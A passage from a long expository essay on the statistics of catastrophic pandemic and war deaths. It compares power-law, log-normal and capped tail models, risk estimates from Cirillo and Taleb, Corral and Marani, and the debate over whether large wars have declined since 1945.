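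At the published ξ and σ, wars that kill a larger share of humanity than any on record contribute about 63% of the shadow mean. Wars that kill more than half of humanity contribute about 45%, and those that kill more than nine-tenths contribute 25%. The shadow mean therefore depends heavily on the shape of the curve between 19% and 100% of the world population.

Corral mainly objects that this shape comes from the chosen formula. In the epidemic data, the transformation moves the largest event, the Black Death, from 137.5 to 138.7 million deaths and the others by even less, so fitting the transformed data is practically the same as fitting the original. The same holds for wars, where the Three Kingdoms move by 11%, from 1.35 to 1.50 billion, but ξ changes by only 0.005. The logarithm makes a difference only where there are no observations, and many other functions consistent with the ceiling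 could replace it.

*Moments of undersampled distributions* (Corral, 2024) tried several of them. It kept the tail exponent at 0.62 (ξ = 1.61), set the ceiling at 8 billion, and calculated the mean size of epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths.

| How the tail ends | Mean deaths |
|---|---|
| Cirillo and Taleb's logarithm | 26.5 million |
| Same logarithm, applied to the square root of the sizes | 20.7 million |
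| Same logarithm, applied to the 0.1 power of the sizes | 3.9 million |
| Power law cut off at the ceiling | 18.3 million |
| Everything above the ceiling counted as killing everyone | 29.9 million |
| Exponential decline on a scale of 4 billion deaths | 12.5 million |
| Exponential decline on a scale of 80 million deaths | 2.7 million |
| Average of the recorded epidemics | 14.0 million |

The lowest figures exaggerate the problem. With the 0.1 power, the Black Death would go from 137.5 million deaths to about 2.7 billion on the transformed scale, so refitting would change the exponent, which Corral held fixed. An exponential decline on a scale of 80 million deaths would also bend the curve within the range of the data. But the formulas that barely change the recorded epidemics still give means from 12.5 to 29.9 million, some of them below the sample average.

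Corral also found that the logarithm makes the probability density grow without limit near the ceiling, roughly in proportion to 1/(H − y). This is because a power law without a ceiling gives some probability to death tolls above H, and the transformation moves all of it below H, much of it to just below. An epidemic that kills almost everyone then becomes more likely than one that kills somewhat fewer. Corral calls this unphysical, and it is hard to think of a reason why epidemics or wars would behave that way.

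Taleb and Cirillo presented smoothness as the advantage of their logarithmic method, objecting that a plain cut-off leaves a "cliff" where the density drops to zero. Corral's simulations show that the cut-off gives a lower mean than their method, not a higher one as they expected, and the algebra confirms this. For a distant ceiling and the same fitted tail, the logarithmic method gives a mean ξ × Γ(2 − 1/ξ) times as large as the cut-off does, where Γ is the gamma function. This ratio is above 1 whenever ξ is above 1, and it is about 1.4 at ξ = 1.6.

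For wars, the two formulas differ more as losses approach the ceiling. The following figures use the published ξ and σ for conflicts with more than 145,000 deaths.

| | Logarithm | Plain cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of more than 100 million deaths | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| Mean deaths | 30 million | 21 million |
| Chance that more than 90% of humanity dies | 1 in 930 | 1 in 8,000 |

More data of the same kind would not soon show which ending is right. Corral calculated that curves for epidemic deaths with different endings are nearly the same up to about 1 billion deaths, though those that end in an exponential decline separate somewhat earlier. A sample of 72 epidemics has about a 1% chance of including at least one with more than 1 billion deaths.

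### Whether a ceiling is enough

Cirillo and Taleb defend their method by arguing that any analysis must account for the ceiling. In their paper on epidemics, they call it wrong and naive to fit the original data, because only the transformed data are unbounded. They are right that the ceiling matters, because in theory a quantity with a finite maximum cannot have a positive ξ in the limit. For a power law with a fixed cut-off, the limiting value is −1, as Albrecher and Beirlant (2025) note in *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry*. The sample mean is not a safe alternative either, since one more very large war could raise it considerably. But in Corral's comparison, every formula with a hard limit at the world population also accounts for the ceiling, so Cirillo and Taleb's argument justifies imposing a ceiling but not preferring the logarithm.

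The data can sometimes help locate the end of a tail. Albrecher and Beirlant describe a test for a cut-off and a way to estimate where it lies. They apply the estimate to yearly flood losses in Germany from 1980 to 2013, measured as a share of the value of all buildings. The losses follow a power law except for the 15 largest, which fall below it. The estimated maximum is 0.28% of that value, far below the obvious ceiling of 100%. Cirillo and Taleb's war data show no such bend, and a test found no significant departure from the fitted generalized Pareto distribution.

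The true limit could nevertheless be well below the world population. Corral expects this for epidemics, because an outbreak can end before reaching everyone even without outside intervention. In a simple model where each case infects one other on average, the size of the largest outbreaks increases much more slowly than the size of the population. Cirillo and Taleb themselves observe that a war in ancient Italy could not have affected Australia, whereas a modern war could spread everywhere. The wars in their data therefore had different ceilings, most of them below the world population at the time.

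Corral concludes that calculating the mean is pointless and recommends other measures of risk. Chen and Wang warn that putting bounds on an infinite-mean model "may give varying or even misleading results", and they recommend methods based on the ranking of the data where an infinite mean cannot be excluded. For wars, that would mean reporting the chance of exceeding 10 or 100 million deaths, which barely depends on how the tail ends. But someone deciding how much to spend on prevention may still need an expected loss. It would then be more honest to report a range of means, calculated under several plausible endings, than a single shadow mean.

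### Deaths per head per year

In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) tried to avoid the ceiling by measuring an epidemic's intensity, which is its deaths divided by the world population when it began and by its duration in years. The 1918 influenza had an intensity of 5.7 deaths per thousand people per year. They chose intensity because it is unbounded and so needs no special assumption about an upper limit.

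Intensity has no fixed maximum because an epidemic can be arbitrarily short. One that killed everyone in three months would have an intensity of 4,000 per thousand per year. But real epidemics take time to spread, so there is probably a practical limit, though nobody knows what it is. The fitted ξ is also 1.40, so the fitted distribution still has an infinite mean.

The ceiling applies again when we estimate the number of deaths, which cannot exceed the population. An intensity of 300 per thousand per year kills 30% of the initial population if it lasts one year and 90% if it lasts three, and it cannot last four. We therefore also need to know how long intense epidemics last, which we cannot learn from the distribution of intensity alone.

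Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, faced this problem when they used the fit to estimate expected losses from future pandemics. They took 1,000 deaths per thousand, or human extinction, as the natural upper bound. Because they did not trust the power law at such high intensities, they treated every epidemic above 17.8 deaths per thousand per year as if it had that intensity. This cut-off comes from a high estimate of 100 million deaths for the 1918 influenza, spread over three years. They call the choice conservative, and they also tried half the cut-off, twice the cut-off and no cut-off.

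With their values of ξ = 1.41 and σ = 0.0113, doubling the cut-off raises the average intensity of epidemics above the threshold by about a quarter, and raising it to 1,000 multiplies the average by about 3.5. Measuring intensity works well for estimating how often an epidemic like that of 1918 will recur, but an estimate of expected deaths still depends on where and how the tail ends.

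## Pandemic deaths: a power law or a tail that falls faster

A ceiling changes the fitted curve only when deaths approach the world population. For death tolls between the largest epidemic on record and that ceiling, the estimates depend on the tail keeping the shape it has in the data. For pandemics, the best-studied alternative to a power law is a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve. On a graph with two logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line and a log-normal tail bends slowly downwards, but the bend can be too slight to see over the range of recorded epidemics.

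### The evidence for a power law

Cirillo and Taleb analysed 72 epidemics with more than 1,000 deaths each, from the Plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. Half of them killed fewer than about 76,000 people, but the average death toll is 4.9 million. The Black Death, at 137.5 million, accounts for 39% of all deaths. COVID-19 appears with only 133,500 deaths because the paper dates from April 2020. With the 3.5 million recorded by mid-2021, it would have ranked ninth.

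Above a threshold of 200,000 deaths, which leaves 25 epidemics, they estimated ξ at 1.62 with a standard error of 0.52. The 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 2.6, so the fit alone does not rule out a ξ below 1 and a finite mean. Cirillo and Taleb concede this in a footnote. They also drew four graphs that point to a heavy tail:

- The exceedance probability, plotted on logarithmic axes, falls roughly along a straight line.
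- The mean excess over a threshold rises as the threshold rises.
- The Hill estimate of ξ stays above 1.
- The largest death toll so far, divided by the total so far, does not approach zero as epidemics accumulate. With a finite mean, it eventually should. In their data it is 65% just after the Black Death and still 39% at the end.

They prefer to treat the mean as infinite because of the Hill estimates and the largest event's lasting share of the total. They also made 10,000 copies of the data in which each death toll varied at random by up to 20%, and ξ was above 1 in every copy. In another 10,000 copies, they removed between one and seven epidemics at random and again found a very heavy tail.

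### A log-normal curve passes the same tests

Corral fitted both curves to the same death tolls. The log-normal fits all 72 epidemics, with a p-value of 0.94. The p-value is the probability that data drawn from the fitted curve would lie at least as far from it as the real data do, so a low value suggests a bad fit. The power law fits only the 43 epidemics with more than about 33,000 deaths, with a p-value of 0.20 and a tail exponent of 0.34, equivalent to a ξ of 2.9.

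The two p-values are not comparable, because Corral's method tries many thresholds and keeps the lowest one with a p-value above 0.20. The power law's 0.20 therefore comes from the method and does not indicate a poor fit. The number of epidemics each curve can describe is more informative. The log-normal can describe more, but it has an extra parameter.

In a likelihood-ratio test that allows for the log-normal's extra parameter, the log-normal does not fit the 21 epidemics with more than about 360,000 deaths significantly better than the power law. It does fit significantly better once smaller epidemics are included. Corral then ran the same test on data simulated from the fitted log-normal. On average, the power law was good enough for the 23 largest simulated events, even though all the data came from a log-normal. The power law's adequate fit to the 21 largest epidemics is therefore no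 evidence against a log-normal.

The simulated data also reproduced three of the four graphs. The mean excess rose with the threshold, the largest event remained a substantial share of the total after 72 events, and the Hill estimate of ξ was positive. The Hill estimate is always positive, because the formula averages logarithms of numbers greater than 1.

Corral's criticism is weaker against the generalized Pareto fit, which can give a ξ of zero or less, and Cirillo and Taleb's estimate is three standard errors above zero. The likelihood-ratio test does not count directly against their curve either, because it compares the log-normal with an exact power law, and a generalized Pareto curve can bend near its threshold. Corral also finds that the estimated tail exponent rises with the threshold, from 0.34 at 33,000 deaths to 0.45 at 360,000 and above 1 at the highest thresholds. The bend accounts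 for part of this rise, since the exponent should increase towards 0.62 with Cirillo and Taleb's parameters. In their table it exceeds 1 only when five or fewer epidemics remain above the threshold, with very wide error bars.

Still, a ξ of 1.62 is about what one would expect if the log-normal were correct. Belzile and Davison's formula for the shape parameter at a finite threshold, applied to Corral's log-normal, gives a ξ of about 2.6 at 200,000 deaths, 1.6 at 10 million and 1.0 at a billion, although ξ tends to zero as the threshold rises. Using ξ to distinguish clearly between a power law and a log-normal would require many epidemics far larger than the Black Death.

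A log-normal tail still allows for very deadly epidemics. When COVID-19 had killed about a million people, Corral calculated the average final death toll of epidemics that reach that number. The 18 such epidemics on record averaged 21 million deaths. The average is infinite under the power law and 109 million under the log-normal.

### What the record leaves out

The list contains only the Black Death between the Japanese smallpox epidemic of 735 and 1485, but at least eleven epidemics from 2008 to 2020. Of the 17 epidemics with fewer than 10,000 deaths, only two come from the first half of the list, which ends in 1813. Corral attributes most of this unevenness to missing records, and names ten epidemics in Spain alone, between 1283 and 1800, that each killed more than 10,000 people and are not in the list. *The Role of Indigenous Epidemic Folk Stories in Shaping Adaptive Disease-Related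 Behaviors* cites a count of 880 years with epidemics in China between 220 BC and 1949.

As with the wars, removing entries at random cannot correct for epidemics that nobody recorded. Missing epidemics that killed fewer than 200,000 people don't affect the estimate of ξ above that threshold. But if many of them killed somewhat more than that, the data contain too few moderate events, and the estimate of ξ is probably too high.

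Corral therefore repeated the analysis with the 50 epidemics from 1485 to 2000, a period that leaves out the Black Death but has a steadier rate of about one epidemic every ten years. The power law's tail exponent hardly changed, from 0.34 to 0.33, and the log-normal again fitted all the events. Both lists are incomplete, to a similar degree in Corral's view, so their similar results do not show that a complete list would give the same answer.

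### The chance of more than a billion deaths

The choice of curve starts to matter beyond the Black Death. Corral's parameters allow a calculation of how likely an epidemic in the list's class, meaning one with at least 1,000 deaths, is to kill more than a billion people. For the power law, one multiplies the share of epidemics above its threshold by the chance that one of those exceeds a billion:

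(43/72) × (33,100/1,000,000,000)^0.344 = 1.7%.

The logarithms of the log-normal have a mean of 10.43 and a standard deviation of 3.60. The share of this bell curve above ln(1,000,000,000) is 0.0021, and the share above ln(1,000) is 0.836. Dividing the first by the second gives a 0.25% probability that a value above 1,000 also exceeds 1,000,000,000.

The same calculation for Corral's other two sets of data gives the following.

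| Data | Power law | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| All 72 epidemics | 1.7% | 0.25% |
| The 50 epidemics from 1485 to 2000 | 2.0% | 0.11% |
| All 72, as shares of the world population at the time | 3.7% | 2.6% |

The last row gives the chance of killing more than 13% of humanity, which was a billion people in 2020.

The first two rows depend on the assumption that the number of deaths follows the same distribution whatever the size of the population. That is hard to believe, because the world population was below a billion during 40 of the 72 epidemics in Cirillo and Taleb's table, so none of those 40 could have killed a billion people. As a share of humanity, the deaths from the Black Death (35%) and the Plague of Justinian (29%) were both well above 13%. The last row therefore covers sizes within the record, and the two curves nearly agree there.

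Measuring deaths as a share of humanity is also problematic, because it turns the 88,000 deaths in Athens into 13 million, as if the disease would have spread in proportion to a world population it never reached. Corral doubts that deaths grow in proportion to the world population and suggests that the local population may be the better comparison. For the log-normal, this choice changes the answer tenfold, more than the sevenfold gap between the curves in the first row.

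None of the figures includes an upper limit on deaths either, so about half of the 1.7% comes from epidemics that would kill more than 8 billion people, roughly the world's population. Simply cutting the curves off there changes the first row to 0.9% and 0.22%, and the last row to about 2% for both curves.

Cirillo and Taleb's fit gives about 0.4%, closer to the log-normal than to Corral's power law, because their ξ of 1.62 is much lower than 2.9. But varying ξ across its 95% interval, with the scale fixed, gives results from 0.001% to 1.9%. With twenty-five epidemics, the uncertainty about the slope of a generalized Pareto tail is larger than the difference between the two rival curves in the first row.

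At one epidemic every ten years, the rate between 1485 and 2000, the first row implies a 16% chance per century under the power law and 2.5% under the log-normal. At one every two years, roughly the rate after 2000, the chances would be 58% and 12%. But the list contains more epidemics per year after 2000 largely because small outbreaks now get recorded, so the higher rate should not be combined with a distribution fitted mostly to older, larger epidemics.

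### Why epidemics might produce either tail

An epidemic grows by multiplication, and a small difference in its growth rate makes a large difference to the final number of deaths. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, start from the equation X = e^r, where r is the total growth over the course of the epidemic. If r has an exponential distribution, with P(r > s) = e^(−s/2), then

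P(X > x) = P(r > ln x) = x^(−1/2),

which is a power law with a tail exponent of ½. But if r follows a bell curve, X is log-normal by definition. Multiplicative growth thus explains why the tail is heavy, but not which of the two shapes it has.

Corral gives another reason to expect a power law, based on a simple model in which each case infects R others on average. If R is below 1, outbreaks die out and their sizes have an exponential tail. If R is above 1, an outbreak either dies out early or grows without limit in an infinite population. If R is exactly 1, the sizes follow a power law, again with a tail exponent of ½. People respond to a large epidemic by avoiding contact, which pushes R down towards 1, so real epidemics may spend much of their course near this point. But if the response pushes R clearly below 1, the tail is exponential again.

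Corral finds a power law reasonable on these grounds, but adds that a theoretical argument does not make the data more conclusive. The model also leaves out superspreading, differences between diseases and the limited size of real populations. The range of the estimates includes both the ξ of 2 from the simplest model and the behaviour of the log-normal.

### Epidemics since 1600

Marani and colleagues compiled a larger and more recent dataset that avoids some of these problems. It covers 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. They had death counts for 182 of these, knew that another 108 had killed fewer than 10,000 people, and had only the dates for the remaining 105. They stopped in 1945 to exclude epidemics that vaccines or effective treatments had ended, and they merged overlapping outbreaks of the same disease. They measured each epidemic's intensity as its deaths per year divided by world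 population.

A generalized Pareto distribution with a ξ of 1.40 describes the intensities over almost four orders of magnitude. The shape and scale estimates stayed about the same when the threshold varied by a factor of 40, and the fit changed little when each intensity varied at random by up to 50%. This is better evidence for a stable shape than the 72 epidemics provide. But the paper includes 105 epidemics without death tolls in the calculation by assuming they were below the threshold, and it does not compare the fit with a log-normal.

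Unlike Cirillo and Taleb, they also modelled how often epidemics begin. Because the number per year varied ninefold over the period, they recalculated the yearly risk for each 20-year window from the number of epidemics in it, keeping the distribution of intensity fixed. If P is the probability that one epidemic stays below some intensity, and n epidemics occur in a year, all of them stay below it with probability Pⁿ. Averaging this over the years in a window gives the probability that no epidemic in a year reaches that intensity.

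An epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza had a return period of 91 years around that time. Calculated from the outbreaks of 2000 to 2019, the return period was 400 years, with a 95% interval from 332 to 489. The interval accounts for errors in the historical death tolls, but not for uncertainty about whether a distribution fitted to data from before 1945 still applies in a world with antibiotics, vaccines and air travel.

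The paper also gives a 38% chance of experiencing a pandemic like COVID-19 in one's lifetime. COVID-19 had killed about 2.5 million people a year, or 0.33 per thousand of the world population, which gave a return period of 59 years. Marani and colleagues then argued that lockdowns and other measures had prevented many deaths. They cited modelling in which an unchecked epidemic would have killed up to eight times as many people in some countries, and applied the factor of eight to the whole world. The return period for that intensity was 209 years, and

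1 − (1 − 1/209)^100 = 38%,

with a lifetime taken as 100 years. Without the multiplier, the same formula gives 82%. With a multiplier of two, it gives roughly two-thirds.

One reason to use some multiplier is that the older epidemics in the data mostly spread without modern countermeasures. But the 38% is the chance of a pandemic eight times as intense as COVID-19 was, and many readers will take it as the chance of one that kills about as many people as COVID-19 did.

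The return periods were also too short, and the probabilities too high, because the computer code counted the epidemics of two successive years as one year's. The journal's *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023), quoted in Likelier's *What are the odds of dying in the next pandemic?*, reports the error. If it doubled every yearly count, the 400-year return period becomes about 800 years and the 38% probability becomes about 21%. The estimate of ξ does not depend on the yearly counts.

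Marani and colleagues calculated that if the rate at which new diseases emerge tripled, as they thought possible within decades, the lifetime chance would rise from 38% to 76%. This assumes that the additional outbreaks are as likely to become extreme as earlier ones. Better surveillance or faster containment could raise the number of recorded small outbreaks without changing the number of large ones.

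### Expected deaths per year

In an earlier paper, *Pandemic risk*, Fan, Jamison and Summers (2017) used a tail with a finite mean and estimated that influenza pandemics kill an average of 720,000 people a year over the long run. They put the expected loss, including a monetary value for the lives lost, at about $500 billion a year, or 0.6% of global income. Studies that counted only lost income had arrived at about $80 billion.

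The moderate part of the curve was fitted to six influenza pandemics since the 1700s, which each killed between 0.03% and 0.08% of the world population. The severe part was fitted to the output of earlier models, including one made for insurers, because the 1918 pandemic is the only historical example. Severe pandemics account for about 95% of the expected deaths, so the total depends mostly on the modelled part.

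They call the distribution very fat-tailed and model it as a generalized Pareto curve with a ξ of 0.75. Their formula only allows values of ξ below 1, so they assumed a finite mean before fitting the curve. This is convenient because the expected loss is then finite even without an upper limit on deaths. But the variance is infinite at this ξ, so the average of even several centuries of pandemics would be a poor check on the 720,000 figure.

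Cirillo and Taleb's heavier tail leads to a similar number. Their shadow mean, which accounts for the ceiling, is 20.1 million deaths for epidemics that killed more than 200,000 people. Their list has 18 of these between 1485 and 2000, an average of one every 29 years, so the expected toll is about 700,000 deaths a year. The agreement is partly accidental, because Fan and colleagues counted only influenza and adjusted for today's population, whereas the 700,000 figure covers all diseases and is not adjusted.

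Some newer estimates use simulations instead of fitting a tail to historical death tolls. Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues (2023), in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, simulated how diseases pass from animals to humans and then spread. *Global health 2050* describes tens of thousands of simulated pandemics, based on historical and biological data. In the simulations, an event as deadly as COVID-19 has a 2 to 3% chance of occurring each year, a return period of 33 to 50 years. A summary by the Center for Global Development gives a 4.2% yearly chance of a respiratory pandemic with about 10 million deaths, or 66% over 25 years.

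At 4.2% a year, one would expect about five such pandemics since 1900, but there have been two, the influenza of 1918 and COVID-19. Chance could easily explain the difference, and the risk may have been lower when fewer people travelled. Unlike a curve fitted to old epidemics, a simulation can account for such changes. But it needs assumptions about how often new diseases emerge and how deadly they are, and the largest simulated pandemics are no better tested against experience than the far end of a fitted tail.

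### Forecasts and precaution

Based on their fit, Cirillo and Taleb argued in 2020 that governments should never base precautions on the average outcomes of models of how an epidemic spreads, though such models may help to explain the epidemic afterwards. With Bar-Yam, they later rejected all single-number forecasts for heavy-tailed quantities. They note that under a power law with a tail exponent of 1.13, an average needs about 10¹⁴ observations to become as reliable as the average of 30 draws from a bell curve. At an exponent of 1 or less, there is no finite average to forecast. Whether a forecast came true would then not prove its method good or bad.

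Even without a power law, the average death toll is a poor prediction for the next epidemic. Under Corral's log-normal distribution, epidemics with at least 1,000 deaths kill 26 million people on average, but about 96% of them kill fewer than that. A prediction of 26 million would almost always be far too high, and occasionally far too low.

The epidemiologist John Ioannidis and the statisticians Cripps and Tanner disagreed with Taleb about what to do next. Their paper *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020) lists forecasts that were badly wrong, including one of more than 23,000 deaths within a month of the US state of Georgia reopening, when 896 people died. They blamed poor data and bad assumptions, and wanted better models that report a full range of outcomes. They replied to Taleb that no serious modeller summarizes a skewed distribution by a single number. The International Institute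 of Forecasters' *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020) describes the disagreement as being about whether forecasts are necessary but unreliable, or unsuitable in principle.

A full distribution is better than a single number, but it has to include the tail, where the historical data are weakest. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who discussed both papers in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), wrote that "point forecasts are close to useless, and distributional forecasts are really hard".

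Ioannidis and colleagues also criticized the list of 72 epidemics as a selection of the most noticed outbreaks in history. The first epidemic on it to originate in sub-Saharan Africa is HIV/AIDS, dated to 1920, and they thought thousands of outbreaks with more than 1,000 deaths might be missing. Taleb and colleagues answered that extreme value theory is meant to be applied to the largest events, and that the list probably includes most, if not all, epidemics with more than 1,000 deaths. They are right that small outbreaks can be left out, because those below the threshold don't affect the fitted tail, but the list is almost certainly less complete than they claimed, since ten Spanish epidemics are missing. They also estimated the exponent from random selections of 30 of the 72 epidemics, but this check has the same limitation as removing a few at random.

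They also disagreed about what happens as people learn about a particular disease. Ioannidis and colleagues accepted extreme scenarios as a guide in the first weeks, and supported an immediate lockdown while tens of millions of deaths seemed possible. They thought governments should drop the implausible scenarios once data had come in on who dies and how often. Taleb and colleagues replied that new knowledge may change the scale of the pandemic but not the properties of the tail.

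Ioannidis and colleagues have the better argument here. A disease that kills 1% of the people it infects cannot kill more than about 80 million out of 8 billion, unless it changes or people catch it repeatedly, so historical epidemics with far higher death rates belong to a different reference class. Taleb and colleagues mention mutation, which is a good reason to keep some probability on worse outcomes, but not to make extreme death tolls as likely as they would be for a disease like the Black Death.

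The shape of the tail does not determine how much a government should give up for a precaution. Taleb and colleagues hold that ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails when averages are unreliable and survival is at stake, so the burden is on others to show that there is no danger. Ioannidis and colleagues ask how extreme an event a government should then prepare for, one with a 0.1% chance or one with a 0.001% chance, and how much it should give up to do so. They compare a long lockdown to fire insurance that costs more than the house. They also want extreme scenarios considered for the harm done by the measures themselves, and cite an estimate of 1.4 million additional tuberculosis deaths by 2025.

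Both sides favoured masks and fewer large gatherings. Taleb and colleagues wanted early quarantines for travellers from distant places, and regarded lockdowns as a painful consequence of acting too late. A heavy tail, whether log-normal or a power law, is a strong reason to take low-harm measures before anyone knows how large an outbreak will become. Whether to keep schools and businesses closed for months depends much more on the disease and the damage closures do.

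## War deaths: whether large wars have become rarer since 1945

No war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as either world war. A curve fitted to the wars of the past two centuries overstates the present risk if large wars have become less likely, but the old rate may still apply if the world has just been lucky. Scholars have argued about this for more than a decade, partly because they measure different things and partly because large wars are so rare that luck is hard to rule out.

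### Richardson's two laws

The meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953) studied deadly quarrels of every size, from murders to world wars. He concluded from the wars between states of 1820 to 1945 that the sizes of wars follow a power law and that new wars begin as a Poisson process. If both are true, a long period without a large war does not make a future one less likely.

Clauset tested the laws on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, including almost 60 years of wars that Richardson could not have used. The data come from the Correlates of War project, whose list includes only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths and counts the Second World War as a single war. New wars began 1.91 years apart on average, and the gaps are compatible with a constant rate (p = 0.13). Clauset fitted a power law with a density exponent of 1.53 to the 51 largest wars, and it is also compatible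 with the data (p = 0.78).

Together the laws give a probability for another war as deadly as the Second World War, which had about 16.6 million battle deaths. Wars above his threshold of 7,061 deaths occur about 28 times a century, and the fitted curve gives each a chance of

(16,634,907/7,061)^(−0.53) = 1.6%

of reaching that size. The expected number is 0.46 per century, so the chance of at least one is 37%. Clauset's own figure is 43%, or one such war every 161 years on average. It comes from many fits to resampled data, not only the best one, which probably explains the difference. Moving the exponent by one standard error either way changes the 37% to 23% or 55%.

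All of these figures assume that the rate and the distribution of sizes are the same today as in 1823.

### Pinker's case for a decline

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that violence of nearly every kind, including war, has declined. His evidence for the decline of war came mainly from the period since 1945. The historian John Lewis Gaddis had called that period the "long peace" in 1986, because the United States and the Soviet Union had avoided an all-out war despite many provocations. Pinker called the period after the Cold War the "New Peace".

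In a review of a book that criticizes Pinker, the economist Michael Spagat summarizes the decline Pinker describes as jagged and reversible. In Spagat's summary, human nature has stayed largely the same and keeps its dark side, but growing trade and states that enforce order have changed the conditions in which people act.

Pinker also calculated how unlikely the long peace would be if the rate of war had not changed. He took the rate of wars between great powers from 1495 to 1945 as a baseline, and found a chance of one in a thousand that 65 years would pass with only one such war, the Korean War. That implies the baseline rate would produce about nine such wars in 65 years on average. With a baseline that starts in 1815, the chance of at most four wars involving a great power was still below 0.4%.

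The political scientist Bear Braumoeller, who wrote *Only the Dead* (2019) partly in response to Pinker, calculated a 24% chance of seven decades without a major war. He counted only wars that involve most of the great powers, such as the Napoleonic Wars and the world wars. These have occurred about twice a century, or with a probability of 2% a year, so the chance of 70 years without one is 0.98^70. That chance would drop below 5% only after about 150 years. In an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, he explained that he and Pinker had used largely the same historical data but counted different events.

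Both results can be correct. Wars involving at least one great power are common enough that a 65-year lull is informative, and Pinker's figures are good evidence that such wars have become rarer. But Braumoeller pointed out that most of the great powers belonged to one alliance after 1945, which makes the figures hard to interpret. The figures are also weak evidence about wars as large as those that began in 1914 and 1939, which have always been much less frequent.

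### A constant process with long quiet periods

Clauset asked whether an unchanging process could produce something like the long peace. He defined a large war as one in the deadliest quarter of wars in the data, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were 19 such wars from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

He then simulated many alternative histories in which the 95 wars began in their actual years, but each received a size drawn at random from the full list of sizes. Of these histories, 62% had a period of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars. The violent years from 1914 to 1939 were more unusual, since only 11% had ten or more large wars within 27 years.

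Clauset's 62% is the probability of such a quiet period anywhere in the 181 years, not only at the end. If the period is fixed in advance and 24 large wars are scattered at random over the whole record, the last 64 years contain five or fewer about 10% of the time. Scholars had already seen the quiet period when they proposed 1945 as its start, but they also had independent reasons for the date, including nuclear weapons and the United Nations. A fair probability is therefore between 10% and 62%, which is too high to reject a constant process but supports one less strongly than Clauset's figure suggests.

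The simulation also keeps the starting years fixed, so it only tests whether wars have become smaller. If fewer wars had started after 1945, every simulated history would have had the same drop.

### Waiting times over two thousand years

Cirillo and Taleb drew a similar conclusion from the gaps between very large conflicts. Conflicts with at least 5 million deaths, civilians included, began 93 years apart on average, and the gaps typically differed from that average by 114 years. They inferred that sixty years without such a conflict is far too short a period to show that the probability has fallen. At a constant rate of one every 93 years, the chance of sixty years without one is e^(−60/93), or 52%.

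But Cirillo and Taleb's average covers two thousand years, and the world population was below a billion for about nine-tenths of that time. Five million deaths were then a much larger share of humanity, and presumably harder to reach. After Cirillo and Taleb rescaled all deaths to the population of 2015, the average wait fell to 35 years, which would give sixty years without such a war a probability of 18%. However, rescaling also raises the death tolls of recent wars. A war in 1965, when about 3.3 billion people were alive, would reach 5 million rescaled deaths with only 2.3 million actual ones, so the period without such a war may be shorter on that measure.

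The waits also depend on which events historians have combined under one name. Cirillo and Taleb mention the Mongol invasions and the Hundred Years' War, which lasted for generations and may never have been single events. Historians merge ancient and medieval conflicts more often than modern ones, which can make the past look as if it had fewer but larger wars. One could split any conflict after 25 years, but Cirillo and Taleb question why the limit should be 25 rather than 17. They varied the death tolls in their analysis, but this does not separate the merged conflicts.

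In a separate test, they could not reject the hypothesis that the 504 conflicts since 1500 were spread evenly over time, and they concluded that humanity has been as violent as usual. Earlier in the same paper, they wrote that the data supported neither a structural change nor the absence of one. Their evidence supports this more cautious statement, because a test of the whole period could easily miss a change in the last 70 of 500 years, and they did not compare the years before and after 1945.

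Cirillo and Taleb's point about heavy tails does not refute Pinker, who had already accepted that very large wars remain possible. In his 2011 book, he discussed Richardson's power law and wrote that a war with 100 million deaths was extremely unlikely, but "not astronomically unlikely". In Sense About Science USA's *Is the Risk of War Declining?* (2015), Spagat defends Pinker by arguing that the book mostly describes the past and offers other evidence for its cautious optimism, such as the spread of democracy, trade and international organizations. Spagat thinks it far-fetched that Europe could descend into another world war, and he does not think another hundred years of data are needed to reach that conclusion.

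That evidence is relevant because we know more about wars than their dates and sizes, but it is hard to quantify. Many people in the 1930s also believed that Europe had outgrown war, and Braumoeller suggests that their complacency may have made Hitler's rise easier.

### Failing to detect a change

Large wars are so infrequent that even a big change in their rate would take a long time to detect. Spagat imagines that the world switched in 1945 from one war with over 10 million deaths every 100 years to one every 500. Even if no such war occurred, 300 years would have to pass before the old rate could be rejected at the usual 5% level. At the new rate, the chance of getting through those 300 years without such a war would be only 55%.

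Clauset's data on large wars are also inconclusive. These wars were about half as frequent after 1940 as before, but a 95% confidence interval for that ratio, calculated from his counts of 19 and five, runs from about one-seventh to four-thirds, so the data are compatible with both no change and a sevenfold fall. Failing to reject "no change" does not show that the rate is constant, because the same test would have failed to reject many other possibilities.

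Clauset acknowledges that his test has little power and cannot exclude a change in the rate of large wars, though he concludes that any change cannot have been dramatic. But halving the rate would be a major success for those who tried to prevent wars after 1945, and his data cannot distinguish a halving from no change.

He also estimated how long the uncertainty will last by extending the post-war pattern of one large war every 12.8 years into the future and comparing it with simulations in which the old process continues. The number of large wars fell below that in 95% of the simulated histories only after about 100 more years. With no large wars after 2003, that would happen only a few decades sooner. The 95% threshold is a convention, and the evidence should shift our opinion gradually before reaching it.

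The enormous changes in world population, the number of states, medicine, trade and weapons since 1823 also give reason to doubt that the process producing wars has stayed strictly constant. Clauset calls it a profound mystery that wars between states nevertheless look like the output of an unchanging process. He suggests that opposite trends may have cancelled out, with Europe becoming more peaceful while wars became more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. If so, the apparent constancy is partly a coincidence, and there is little reason to expect it to last.

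### Searching for the date of a change

Researchers can instead estimate the date from the data, using a change-point analysis. They split the record at every possible year, measure how much the two parts differ, and keep the year with the largest difference. Some year will always have the largest difference, so they then have to check how large a difference would arise by chance.

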